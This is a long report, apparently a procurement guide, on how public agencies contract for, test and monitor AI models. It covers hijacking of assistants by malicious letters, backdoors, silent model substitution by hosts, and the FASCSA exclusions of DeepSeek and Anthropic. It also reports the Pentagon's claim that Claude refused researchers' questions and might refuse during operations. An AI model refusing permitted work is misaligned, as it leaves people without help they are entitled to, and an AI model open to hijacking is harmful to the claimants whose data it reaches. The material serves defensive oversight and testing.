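A small integrator can be required to give the government 30 days' notice even when the model developer promises its customers less. It is unlikely to persuade a large developer to change its standard terms. PSC asked GSA for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it.

A buyer can reduce the burden without giving up the important checks. It can accept an existing security certificate or audit report, as GSA does, instead of commissioning a new one. It can also do some checks itself, such as downloading the base model and comparing hashes. Deadlines that depend on another company can run from the day the integrator learns of a change. An integrator that runs a pinned copy of an open-weight model can promise a notice period much more easily, because it decides when to replace the model.

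By contrast, a small buyer, such as a town that wants 50 licences, can't expect a large software company to rewrite its terms, and Zava cautions private buyers against assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. Small public buyers can instead buy through a larger body's contract. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Schedule, which state and local governments can also use, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported. GSA can also remove products, so these buyers should check what the Schedule currently offers and whether their own order includes the clause. Small buyers can also use shared templates, such as the vendor agreement from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that the city of San José started.

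If a town can negotiate only a few terms, it should ask for the name of the model and its host, notice before either changes, permission to test, and a ban on training with its data. An honest supplier can meet these terms with little effort or expense. Permission to test is particularly valuable because the town can have a university or a group of neighbouring authorities do the testing. If the supplier refuses, the town can still limit what it puts into the system. A product with an undisclosed host may be acceptable for drafting public notices, but not for medical certificates.

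### The benefits agency's requirements

The first problem is that the agency has no contract with the reseller. Flow-down clauses make the reseller answerable to the integrator, but don't necessarily let the agency enforce anything itself. The integrator should add a term to its hosting agreement with the reseller that lets the agency, or an auditor the agency appoints, inspect the servers and obtain logs directly. The agency should ask to see this term before awarding the contract, because otherwise the integrator may find out too late that the reseller won't sign it.

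The remedies also have to allow for the tests' error rates. If the agency tested for substitution every month with a 5% false-positive rate, an honest host would have a 46% chance of at least one flag in a year. If the agency acted only when a second test also raised a flag, that chance would fall to about 3%, assuming the errors were independent. A second flag still wouldn't prove substitution, so the contract should make it grounds for an inspection, with termination depending on what the inspection finds.

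The periods and thresholds in the table are suggestions for this example.

| Requirement | Evidence accepted | Who supplies it | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the base model, its version and any distillation | Signed AI-BOM, download record and training logs | Integrator | Ten working days to correct an error; termination for a deliberate false statement |
| Start from a genuine copy of the base model | Hash and signature that match the developer's | Integrator; the agency repeats the check | No launch until the integrator rebuilds from a verified copy |
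| Use no undeclared weights | Supervised comparison of the fine-tuned weights with the base model | Integrator gives access; an independent tester compares | Full access to training records; termination if the tester confirms a breach |
| Serve the agreed weights at the agreed precision | Rank test, or hardware attestation if the host offers it | Agency runs the test; reseller supplies attestation and server access | Explanation and retest, then inspection; refund and correction if the inspector confirms a substitution |
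| Resist malicious letters | No successful attack in 3,000 trials, plus a report from skilled testers | Agency's testers, in a duplicate system that the integrator provides | No access to the case system until the integrator fixes the fault and the testers repeat the attack |
| Give 30 days' notice of a new model, precision, host or system prompt | Written notice, updated AI-BOM and test access to the new version | Integrator, with information from the reseller | Agency may keep the old version during testing; suspension after an unannounced change |
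| Keep data on named servers, separate from other customers' data and out of training | Data-flow record, security certificate and access logs | Reseller, through the integrator | Immediate suspension; incident report within 72 hours |
| Return and delete data at the end | Successful trial export; signed deletion record that covers backups | Integrator and reseller | Agency withholds the final payment |

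## Barring a supplier or a country of origin

The benefits agency's requirements assume that the integrator's base model is eligible. A government can bar agencies in advance from using a supplier's products, however well they do in tests. Some exclusions name one company, while others cover every supplier from a country. An exclusion saves each agency the work of testing, but officials still need a good reason to distrust the supplier and a way to recognise its models inside other companies' products.

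The main US law for barring a supplier or a country of origin is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It grew out of a 2017 directive that barred federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. In 2026 US officials used the Act against the Chinese company DeepSeek and the American company Anthropic, for very different reasons.

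### How FASCSA works

The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, with members from seven parts of the government, including GSA, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice, according to a rule published on GovInfo. The Council can recommend an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying a product or dealing with a supplier, or a removal order, which requires them to remove what they already have. It must first assess the risk, consider less intrusive options and notify the supplier, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

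The secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence can each turn a recommendation into an order. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the first such order, which the intelligence director's office issued against the software company Acronis. The order took effect in July 2025, but the office didn't publish it until September.

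Section 4713, another part of the Act, allows the head of an agency to exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. The agency head must find that the supplier presents a significant supply-chain risk, that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic.

A standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, sets out contractors' duties, and they must pass it on to all their subcontractors. They have to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. If an order could affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied the excluded product to the government or used it to perform the contract. They have three business days to report anything they find.

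According to National Law Review, the inquiry covers information the contractor already has and does not require an audit. An integrator that never recorded its base model could therefore search its files in good faith and find nothing to report. The three days run from discovery, not from the date of the order, so a contractor that checks SAM.gov quarterly could learn of an exclusion months late without missing a deadline. An agency that needs a faster or more thorough answer has to ask for it, for example by requiring an updated AI-BOM whenever an order comes out.

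### The DeepSeek orders

On 20 October 2026 DHS published an order against DeepSeek and its affiliates. Civilian agencies must exclude the companies' products from new purchases, approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove any they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Private companies can still use DeepSeek outside their federal work.

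The order had already been in force for almost three months. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) dates it to 24 July, citing the Federal Register notice. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, which quotes the signed order, gives the same date. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June, which is probably a mistake.

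Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies presumably received it earlier, but a contractor that first heard of it in October was too late to ask its agency to request an exception.

An agency can ask DHS to exempt it, waive particular actions or allow more time. It has to name the product, explain why it needs the exception, and describe any other steps it would take to reduce the risk. CISA decides each request, and the secretary must review the whole order every year.

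Researchers may need exceptions too. CAISI, part of a civilian department, evaluated DeepSeek's models on its own servers and would apparently need permission to keep them under the order's wording. An earlier law passed by Congress, which bars the DeepSeek application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, includes exceptions for national security and research, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

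The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence have issued their own DeepSeek orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither order includes reasons, and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations. It is odd that the agencies with the most sensitive information have the narrower orders, although other rules also restrict what they can use.

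China's foreign ministry objected to the civilian order, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı*, a report by the Turkish technology site Tamindir.

### Hosted service or downloaded weights

Most of the reasons DHS gave for the order concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. An agency that runs the downloaded weights on an isolated machine avoids those risks but not the ones in the model itself.

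| Reason DHS gave | DeepSeek's own service | Weights on the agency's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers go to servers in China, where the authorities can demand data | Applies | Does not apply if the agency blocks outside connections |
| DeepSeek collects personal details from account holders and may track their devices | Applies | Does not apply, since users need no DeepSeek account |
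| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies; the agency can check the files for code but can't rule out a backdoor |
| The models may give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Applies | Applies; the agency can test for this |

The evidence for the data risks is much stronger than the evidence for malware. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS warned of possible malware or other vulnerabilities in the models and cited research on the iPhone app. A flaw in an app is not evidence of a flaw in the model's weights. DHS could have made a better case by citing CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models were far easier to hijack than those built on leading US models.

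According to Tamindir, the order doesn't separately mention agencies that run the public weights themselves. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, reads the order's general wording as covering copies hosted in the US. She considers that excessive because US hosting removes most of the data risks. Her objection seems right for a model that summarises published reports on an isolated server. It is less convincing for an assistant that reads letters from strangers and can open case files, because an easily hijacked model is dangerous in that role wherever it runs.

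### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

DHS doesn't appear to have defined this phrase, so a contractor has to guess how broadly it applies. The middle column of the table gives a plausible but unofficial reading.

| Product | Does the phrase cover it? | How a contractor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sends requests to DeepSeek's API | Almost certainly | Data-flow records and network logs |
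| Software that runs DeepSeek's weights on US servers | Probably | AI-BOM and file hashes |
| A model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | Probably | Training records or a lineage test |
| A model trained from scratch partly on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear | Training records |
| Ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | Unclear | Usually only by asking the programmers |

ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* interprets the ban most broadly, as covering any technology built with the models' help. On that reading, it could be unlawful for agencies to keep an accounting program if one programmer used a DeepSeek chatbot to help write it. Tamindir cites The Register, a technology news site, which couldn't tell whether DHS meant to ban API access or every program written with DeepSeek's help. The Register also warned that agencies might use DeepSeek unknowingly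 through gateways such as OpenRouter.

International Business Times UK points out that the purchasing rule names only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal rule also covers third-party products. Read literally, the rules would let an agency buy a third-party product built on DeepSeek and then require the agency to remove it immediately. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) describes both rules as covering third-party services, so contractors would be unwise to rely on the gap.

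DHS could fix most of this by specifying that it means products that send data to DeepSeek, products that contain its weights, and models that began from those weights. Agencies can check all three, at least with the supplier's help. If DHS also wants to cover distillation, it should say so and require suppliers to declare it. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the challenge will be making such requirements clear and "technically enforceable".

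### What other governments have banned

Most earlier bans concerned the app or the hosted service. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan and Australia among other governments that had blocked or banned the app on official devices. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* adds Belgium and reports restrictions on civil servants in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands.

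US states also moved quickly to restrict DeepSeek. New York banned the DeepSeek application from state devices and networks on 10 February 2025. Virginia followed a day later, becoming the third state with a ban, after Texas and New York, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

An agency can enforce a ban on an app fairly easily by blocking its web addresses. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported that the US Department of Agriculture blocked DeepSeek's addresses in January 2025 and had recorded one attempt to reach them by that June. The Transportation Department had some trouble blocking every address at first. But blocking addresses can't detect DeepSeek's weights inside a product that runs on another company's servers.

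In June 2025, members of Congress proposed the No Adversarial AI Act. As introduced, it would ban DeepSeek on government devices and create a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries, with a procedure for removal. A single registry would be easier for contractors to follow than separate orders with different wording. The removal procedure matters because companies change owners and release new models, and a finding about one model can soon go out of date.

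### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. According to an Anthropic court filing reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, it said, to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

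On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), made the findings that section 4713 requires. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a separate defense law, section 3252 of Title 10.

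The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a model whose developer might object to a mission. It showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon on this point. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

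Anthropic argued that Hegseth had used a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to punish it for its views on AI safety, and that the label damaged its reputation more than ending a contract would have. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That weakens a claim of urgent danger, though replacing a system in use takes time even when the danger is real.

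### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and won one case. The results differed largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
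| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Court set the designation aside | Court upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

The California court found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. It also found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

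In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". In their view, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still found that the company had enough influence, because it trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

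The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing less intrusive would work, because checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain. It found that Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's speech. It disagreed with the California court on that last point, and the difference in wording between the two laws doesn't explain why.

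Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should be read in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an ordinary software company that can push updates to its customers or cut off those who don't pay.

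Under the majority's reading, the definition barely distinguishes one AI supplier from another, since every developer shapes its model through training. Suppliers are protected mainly by the findings that the agency head must make, and the court reviewed those findings with considerable deference. The ruling is not evidence that anyone tampered with Claude. The majority did not dispute the California court's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, so a foreign government or a US city shouldn't treat the exclusion as a failed security test.

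Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition broad enough to cover an ordinary software update.

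According to Steptoe, the Pentagon still hadn't posted a formal order on SAM.gov by 19 October, so the routine check would not have found one. Contractors have instead received contract changes and requests to certify that they don't use Claude. The clause covers only use "as part of the performance of the contract", but it's unclear whether that includes systems such as a personnel system that supports the staff doing the work. Some contractors may drop Claude altogether to be safe, which would give the exclusion a wider effect than the law requires.

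### The case for barring suppliers

An exclusion is easy for agencies to apply. A purchasing officer can compare a supplier's name with a list in minutes, while a proper hijacking test takes several days of expert work. A central body can also use intelligence that it can't share with every town or benefits office.

Exclusions also address risks that tests miss, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger or a change that the supplier makes next year. If a foreign government can compel the supplier to hand over data or change the hosted model, that risk remains even if the model tests well today. A buyer that can't see inside a product has reason to consider who made it and who can change it. During oral argument in the Anthropic case, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

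These arguments are strongest for a hosted service, where the agency depends on the supplier every day. If the agency downloads the weights instead, the supplier cannot change the model afterward unless the agency installs an update. A backdoor in the weights would remain, but the supplier could no longer read the agency's data directly.

### Where the argument weakens

Enforcement gets harder as more companies are involved in supplying a model. A customer that checked only the supplier's name would have missed Composer 2's Chinese base model. Lineage tests can help despite their false alarms, but contractors don't have to run them to meet FASCSA's requirement for a reasonable inquiry. Honest suppliers could therefore lose sales under a ban while careless or dishonest ones keep selling.

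Barring a whole country also excludes products that may be safe, such as GLM-5.2, which did well in CAISI's hijacking tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency is choosing among 100 products, ten of them from a country it could bar. Serious hidden faults affect 2% of those ten and 0.5% of the other 90, so the expected number of faulty products is 0.2 in the first group and 0.45 in the second. Barring the country would remove only 31% of the expected faulty products, even though its products are four times as likely to be faulty, and 98% of the products excluded would be sound.

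Whether barring a country's AI products is worthwhile depends on what the agency loses. If a domestic product does the same work for a similar price, the agency loses little by excluding ten products from the barred country. It loses more if one of the ten is an open-weight model that it could run and inspect itself, and the alternative is a closed service. The ban would then protect the agency against a developer in that country but take away most of its access for an audit.

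Origin rules also don't address domestic suppliers' faults. An American developer can collect poisoned training data, and an American host can quantize a model without telling customers. CyberScoop notes that some of DHS's privacy concerns about DeepSeek could apply to US models too. Labeling a country "trusted" is harmful if staff skip the tests because of it. The preference for US-run systems in GSA's clause carries the same risk, although the clause also gives agencies a right to test.

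Governments can also use exclusions for purposes other than security. TechNet and three other trade associations backed Anthropic in court, and their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) objects to security findings becoming a pretext in contract disputes. In March 2026, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) observed that the Pentagon was threatening an American developer with a blacklist while placing no similar restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Pentagon had blocked access to DeepSeek on staff computers in January 2025, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but that block was much milder than an exclusion that reaches contractors.

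Diplomacy and trade policy can also affect such lists. Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* reports that the US held off adding DeepSeek to its export blacklist during a tense period with Beijing, and that the Commerce Department didn't directly explain why the list hadn't been updated. Export controls have different aims from procurement rules, so a company's absence from that list doesn't show that its products are safe to buy.

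### A rule an agency can apply

Exclusion works best when it targets something the supplier can do to the buyer. For a hosted service, an agency can ask which companies receive its data, who can change the model, and which governments can compel them. If the answers are unacceptable, it should reject the service without paying for tests. This rule would exclude DeepSeek's own API from almost any government use, along with any domestic reseller that forwards requests to that API.

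Whether an agency accepts downloaded weights should depend on how it will use them. Suppose the March release behind the benefits agency's assistant came from a Chinese developer that no order covers. The agency could still refuse it because the assistant handles medical records and nobody can rule out a backdoor. But the same reasoning applies to a French or American model with secret training data, so the agency should limit the assistant's access and run the hijacking tests wherever the model comes from. It could reasonably accept the Chinese model for work on published documents, on a server with no outside connections.

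If an order does cover the model, the agency has to comply whatever its tests show. It can still make the order more workable by telling bidders exactly which weights and services they must declare and asking for the evidence before award. Governments that issue such orders should publish their reasons wherever secrecy allows, as DHS did for DeepSeek and the Pentagon did not. Suppliers can then correct mistakes, and other buyers can judge whether the reasons apply to their own planned use.

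## Checking again after the contract is signed

The benefits agency's audit describes the assistant as it was on the day the agency accepted it. After that, the integrator may rewrite the system prompt or bring in a new subcontractor, and the reseller may update its software, retire the model or move to another company's servers. Attackers also find new techniques, so even an unchanged assistant can become easier to hijack.

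### How often hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues used their cheap test of token probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a buyer would see two or three changes during a three-year contract. Nine of the 37 suspected changes were at Fireworks, which had 14 endpoints in the study, and none were at OpenAI, which had 19.

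Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Nobody confirmed the changes, and some may have been harmless. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. A customer without a contractual right to an answer might not learn any more.

A newer test by some of the same researchers doesn't need token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which on 29 January began answering requests that used the name Mistral 7B with a different Mistral model, which has 14 billion weights.

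Under the rules in Together AI's *Deprecations*, the company redirects requests to a new version after three days' notice if it considers that version an upgrade of the same model. If the differences are larger, it gives two weeks' notice and customers have to switch themselves. It classed the Mistral replacement as an upgrade, although the new model was twice the size of the old one.

Other hosts also redirect requests from one model to another. A developer posting as martin-helmich on the Drupal software project's website reported that the host mittwald was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 24 billion weights to one with 14 billion. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) announced that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go to the more expensive Kimi K2.6 from 30 May. These hosts announced the changes, but an agency that buys through an integrator may never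 see the notice.

A host's recommended replacement can also come from another developer or country. Together AI suggested replacing Google's Gemma 4 31B with a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* lists a DeepSeek model as the replacement for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An integrator that followed that advice for a US civilian agency would probably now have to remove the model under the DHS order.

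### Faults that the supplier doesn't notice

Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but on Amazon's Bedrock misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. A customer testing only through Bedrock could therefore have missed a fault that was serious elsewhere.

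The routing bug began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. Its own evaluations missed the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for six weeks in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model's weights hadn't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt that limited the length of its answers. Weeks of internal testing hadn't revealed any harm from the prompt, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Fixing the model version wouldn't have protected a customer from these changes, so an agency needs to test the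 whole product as well as the model.

### A routine for re-testing

The agency should first pin the model version wherever the supplier allows it. With an API, this usually means requesting a dated release. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one dated version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. But a pinned model keeps its security flaws, and the supplier will eventually retire it. The agency should also avoid models labelled "preview", which Together AI, for example, can withdraw with less than 24 hours' notice.

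At acceptance, the agency should store a private set of test letters and the assistant's answers to them. Staff can then test each new version on the same letters and compare the results letter by letter. Suppose a new version gets 15 of 300 letters wrong that the old one got right, and corrects six of the old one's errors. Accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, but if the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. A test of this size can detect a large drop in quality but will often miss a small one.

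The host sees the test letters every time the agency uses them and could learn to recognise them. The agency should therefore keep some letters unused until another test suggests a problem.

The method from Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 study is better suited to frequent checks. With random sampling turned off, a model normally begins its answer to a prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and the model sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the model can upset this balance. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then asked each prompt three times at every check. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

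They found suitable prompts at up to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. A host could easily recognise these prompts because they are single tokens. The test also doesn't show what changed, and the agency would need the integrator to give it direct access to the model, without the assistant's instructions. The agency could run this test weekly and the rank test, which uses realistic letters, every three months. Once a year, skilled testers should try new hijacking attacks.

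Every notice of a change should also lead to a re-test, but the agency needn't repeat the whole audit.

| Change | What to check again | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new host | Data flow, security certificate, rank test | Lineage and backdoor scan |
| New base model, same host | Origin, hash and signature, lineage, backdoor scan, hijacking, accuracy and bias | Host's security certificate |
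| New system prompt or filter | Hijacking, accuracy and bias | Hashes and lineage |
| New subcontractor that handles data | Eligibility, data flow, contract terms | Tests of the model |

Finally, the agency should log the time of each request, the model name requested, the name returned, and the versions of the system prompt and settings. The returned name may be wrong after a redirect, but the agency can still use the log to find which claimants' letters the assistant processed between two tests. The log can contain personal data, so it needs the same protection as the case files.

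### False alarms over a year

If a test has a false-positive rate α and the agency runs it k times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

as long as the errors are independent. A weekly test with a 1% false-positive rate has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. At the 5% rate that Zhu, Ye and colleagues used for the rank test, the chance would be 93%. To keep it near 5%, the agency needs a rate of about 0.1% per test.

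A stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose a test compares average scores and catches a particular change 80% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% rate, the same number of queries would catch it only 53% of the time. The agency would need about 54% more queries to get back to 80%. Without the extra queries, the test would reach 80% only for changes at least 24% larger.

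Repeating a failed test is more efficient. The agency can use a looser 3% threshold and act only if an immediate repeat also fails.

| Weekly rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching the change in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 1% | 41% | 80% |
| One test at 0.1% | 5% | 53% |
| One test at 0.1%, with 54% more queries | 5% | 80% |
| One test at 3%, repeated if it fails | 5% | 81% |

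The last rule needs few extra queries, because an unchanged service would fail the first test only once or twice a year. But it works only if the errors in the two tests are independent. If the stored answers are unrepresentative, both tests will be wrong in the same direction, so the reference sample should be much larger than the weekly one. The agency should also repeat the test at a different time of day, in case a busy server caused the first result.

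Waiting to confirm that a change persists is another way to reduce false alarms. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This filters out brief disturbances but would delay the response to a serious fault, so it suits low-risk uses better than medical letters.

### When a test fails

After a second failure, the agency should check whether its own staff or the integrator changed a setting. It should then ask the integrator which model version, numerical precision, host and system prompt are in use, and when each last changed. The agency can then set up the reference model to match the running system and repeat the test. Mitchel Herckis of the security company Wiz suggests in FedTech's *How Federal Agencies Can Inventory and Govern AI Systems With AI-BOMs* (2026) that contracts require an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) for the running system on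 request.

To limit the damage while it waits for an answer, the agency can immediately cut off the assistant's access to the case system and stop sending it medical certificates, while still using it for letters without sensitive details. The agency should suspend the service if the integrator has no explanation within, say, two working days, or at once if data has gone to an undeclared company.

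Replacing a product makes sense if an inspection confirms deliberate substitution, or if the supplier can't restore a version that passes the tests. An honest mistake that the supplier corrects quickly is a poor reason to replace it.

### What replacement takes

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a well-documented case of large-scale replacement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. Software built around the model also has to change. Palantir's Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Developers expected to lose the agents they had created to sift data, and some staff went back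 to searching datasets by hand in Excel.

One contractor told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon moved faster. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had been transferred by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after Hegseth ordered the phase-out and over a month past his deadline (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). These reports give no total cost.

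Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and the department now wants several. A smaller agency could keep one tested alternative, preferably on a different host so that one company's failure doesn't stop both. It would have to run its test letters on the second model every few months, because that model will change too.

The agency also needs its own copies of the prompts, test letters, expected answers and fine-tuning data, in formats that another supplier can use. Prompts written for one model may work poorly on another, so the agency should test them on a backup model before an emergency. Caseworkers should also still be able to process letters without the assistant. For a small agency, that may be a cheaper fallback than a second model.

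### When the reseller replaces the benefits agency's model

Suppose that, in the second year, the reseller gives the integrator three days' notice that it will stop hosting models built on the March release and redirect requests to the developer's September release. The switch would remove the integrator's fine-tuning as well as the old base model, since the fine-tuning exists only in the integrator's weights.

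The integrator must give the agency 30 days' notice, so it has to keep the old version running. It can ask the reseller for a dedicated server, which Together AI offers for some retired models. It can also take its weights to another host, which a customer of a closed model couldn't do. The agency would then check the new host's security and data handling, and run the rank test against the same reference as before.

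Meanwhile, the integrator can fine-tune the September release on the same 20,000 letters and supply a new AI-BOM. The agency treats the result as a new base model and repeats the tests in the table. If the model passes, the integrator can send it a small share of the letters at first and keep the old version ready to take over. The agency stores a new set of reference answers before the full switch.

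If the reseller makes the change without telling anyone, the weekly test is likely to catch it, and a repeat test confirms the result. The agency then cuts off the assistant's access to the case system and returns medical letters to caseworkers.

At 50,000 letters a month, about 11,500 have gone through the assistant since the last clean test. Checking them all at three minutes each would take about 580 hours. The agency should start with cases in which a caseworker relied on a summary to refuse or reduce a benefit, then check a random sample of 300 others. If the sample contains serious errors, the agency should review the rest, as well as letters processed before the last clean test, because that test could have missed the change.

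## Who does the testing, and what it costs

Caseworkers can judge whether a summary matches a letter, and a technician can schedule the benefits agency's weekly test. Comparing weights or inventing new attacks on the assistant takes specialists, whom most public bodies struggle to hire. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 70% of the 87 that replied named skills as a barrier to adopting AI, and the shortage is probably worse for people who can find a backdoor.

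An agency can test a product itself, use a government-wide body, hire a private assessor, or rely on the supplier. The table describes the usual position of each.

| Tester | Skills | Access | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agency | Knows the work well; has few AI specialists | Whatever the contract allows | No financial tie to the supplier, but may want its own purchase to succeed | Mostly staff time | Days for simple tests |
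| Shared government body | Often the best in government | Can get unreleased models, but rarely the finished product | Independent of suppliers, but open to political pressure | Many agencies share it | Agencies may have to wait |
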